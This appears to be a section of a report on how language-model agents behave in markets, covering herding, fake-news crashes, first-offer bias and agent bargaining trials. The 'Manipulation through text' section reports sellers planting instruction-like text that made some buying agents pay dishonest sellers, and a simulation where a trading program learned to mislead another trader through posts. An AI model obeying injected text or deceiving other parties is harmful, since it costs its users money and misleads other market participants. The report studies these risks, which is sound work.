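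Using several models helps to some extent. In the quiz markets, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. At 0.40, ten models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. But Ross and colleagues found no significant difference between pairs of models from the same company and pairs from different companies. A bank that switches suppliers to act differently from other traders may therefore differ from them less than it expects.

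### Evidence from real trading

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined live trading recommendations and found that the models tended to err in the same direction, by expecting prices to rise. It also describes research which found that orders in the shares of hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. People may have placed many of those orders after asking a chatbot, so similar advice from chatbots could affect a market before agents trade in it on their own.

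However, six leading models did not all make the same trades in a contest with real money. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave each model $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, with the same instructions and data. After about two weeks, one model had gained around 22%, while another had lost more than 60%. But borrowing magnified every gain and loss, and one short contest can't separate differences in strategy from luck.

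*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language-model trading, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents. Economists have had these measures for decades, but to apply them to agents, they need to know which trades the agents made, and exchanges' records don't necessarily include that information.

### Simulated runs and crashes

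The same market can behave very differently depending on the kind of program trading in it. Economists writing for the ECB, the euro area's central bank, simulated investors who could withdraw their money from a fund. Withdrawing early can be sensible if others are about to do it, even when the fund is sound. The investors that used Q-learning, an older method, all withdrew, even when economic conditions were strong. The language-model investors never withdrew in strong conditions, but were hard to predict in middling ones.

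Language models performed much worse when the shock was false news. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three recent models a shareholding and a fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models also sold everything when shown the fake press release that fooled human investors in 2000 and wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes.

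Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market with hundreds of agents that made decisions as these models did. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because all the agents sold their whole holdings within one decision cycle. In another test, without false news, agents that sold when prices dropped deepened a fall the size of the 2010 Flash Crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large companies' shares did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. Two other controls prevented both effects: an automatic order freeze that didn't wait for the language model, and fixed loss limits outside the model.

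Such controls were missing from the academic designs Wang and Saxena reviewed. None of the 15 papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model. Seven teams had published their code, and none of it enforced a loss limit or a maximum holding outside the model. The ratings involved a lot of judgement, since a separate assessment by a language model differed from more than half of them. Academic prototypes also lack protections that a real trading system would have, such as the checks American brokers must run on every order.

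These designs matter mainly because amateurs can copy them. The most popular has more than 100,000 stars, a form of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Wang and Saxena, the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading by September 2026. In a British survey published in October 2026, only 2% of financial firms reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Small investors may therefore be handing trades to agents faster than banks are.

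In *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank will compare the decisions of language-model portfolio managers with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The comparison should show whether language models cause any herding or the market's design would produce it anyway. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, suggests the work could also test whether giving agents different goals reduces herding. Business Quarter still described the project as under way on 27 November 2026, and no results seem to have appeared.

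### Agents that take the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which 100 buying agents bargained with 300 selling agents over goods and services such as restaurant meals and home repairs. The buying agents could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. With good search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers. They did worse as the market grew, and most contacted only a few businesses even when the search returned many.

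Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Replying first gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did, depending on the model. If three builders quote $900, $800 and $700 in that order, an agent that accepts the first quote costs its user an extra $200. Builders would then gain more from faster software than from lower prices, as high-speed traders gain from faster connections.

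This race should be easier to end than the one on stock exchanges, because nothing forces a buyer's agent to accept the first quote. It could wait ten minutes and compare all the replies, much like a batch auction with one buyer. Its user would benefit even if nobody else's agent did the same. Developers may also be able to train away the bias, which comes from models available in 2025. Speed would still matter for things that can sell out, such as concert tickets.

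*Project Deal* (2026) describes a small trial that Anthropic ran with real goods and money. Sixty-nine employees each received a budget of $100 and told a Claude agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents haggled with one another without asking their users to approve the terms, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, some people had a stronger model than others. The stronger model got better prices, but the people with the weaker one did not rate their deals as less fair. The participants all worked for one company and had little reason to cheat one another, so the trial is weak evidence about bargaining between strangers.

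If that result holds more widely, users can't judge their agents by how satisfied they feel. A shopper who pays $65 for a used bicycle doesn't see that another agent would have got it for $50. Trading firms can at least compare their results with a public price.

### Manipulation through text

Bansal and colleagues also let some sellers use misleading claims or text written to look like instructions. Some models resisted nearly every attempt, while others sent all their payments to dishonest sellers. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which hidden instructions still worked on recent models from several leading companies, though newer models may resist better.

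One program can also learn to mislead others without anyone telling it to. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a learning program traded for profit and controlled a language model that posted on a social network. The program learned to use the posts to mislead another trader that followed market mood, which raised the program's profit by about 50%. Reinforcement learning, the older of the two methods, found this strategy, and the language model wrote the posts.

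### Which effects depend on language models

Most of these outcomes have a counterpart in older markets, although language models often change what brings them about:

| Outcome | In older programs | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| High prices without an agreement | After very long training in simulations | Within a few hundred rounds, sometimes depending on the wording of instructions |
| Many traders acting alike | When they use similar rules or react to the same prices | Also when separate firms' models share training or read the same text |
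| Races for speed | Where the market's rules reward whoever is first | Also where an agent simply prefers the first offer |
| Manipulation | Mainly through fake orders, prices or clicks | Also through ordinary language |
| Unequal bargaining | Faster firms win | Stronger models get better terms, and users may not notice |

Similar mistakes caused by shared training are the problem most clearly tied to language models, since trading firms have tended to build their own prediction models. The same general-purpose model can set prices, choose shares and hire builders, so one flaw could appear in markets that have nothing else in common. Lopez (2025) notes that language-model traders also differ in having no clear rules or objective. An investigator can check whether a market-making program followed its formula, but has much less to check against when an agent was asked only to "trade sensibly".

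A seller that keeps its price high or an investor that sells on bad news can look reasonable when viewed alone. Detecting a pattern across sellers or investors requires records from many firms, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had recorded how agents from different firms interact in a live market.
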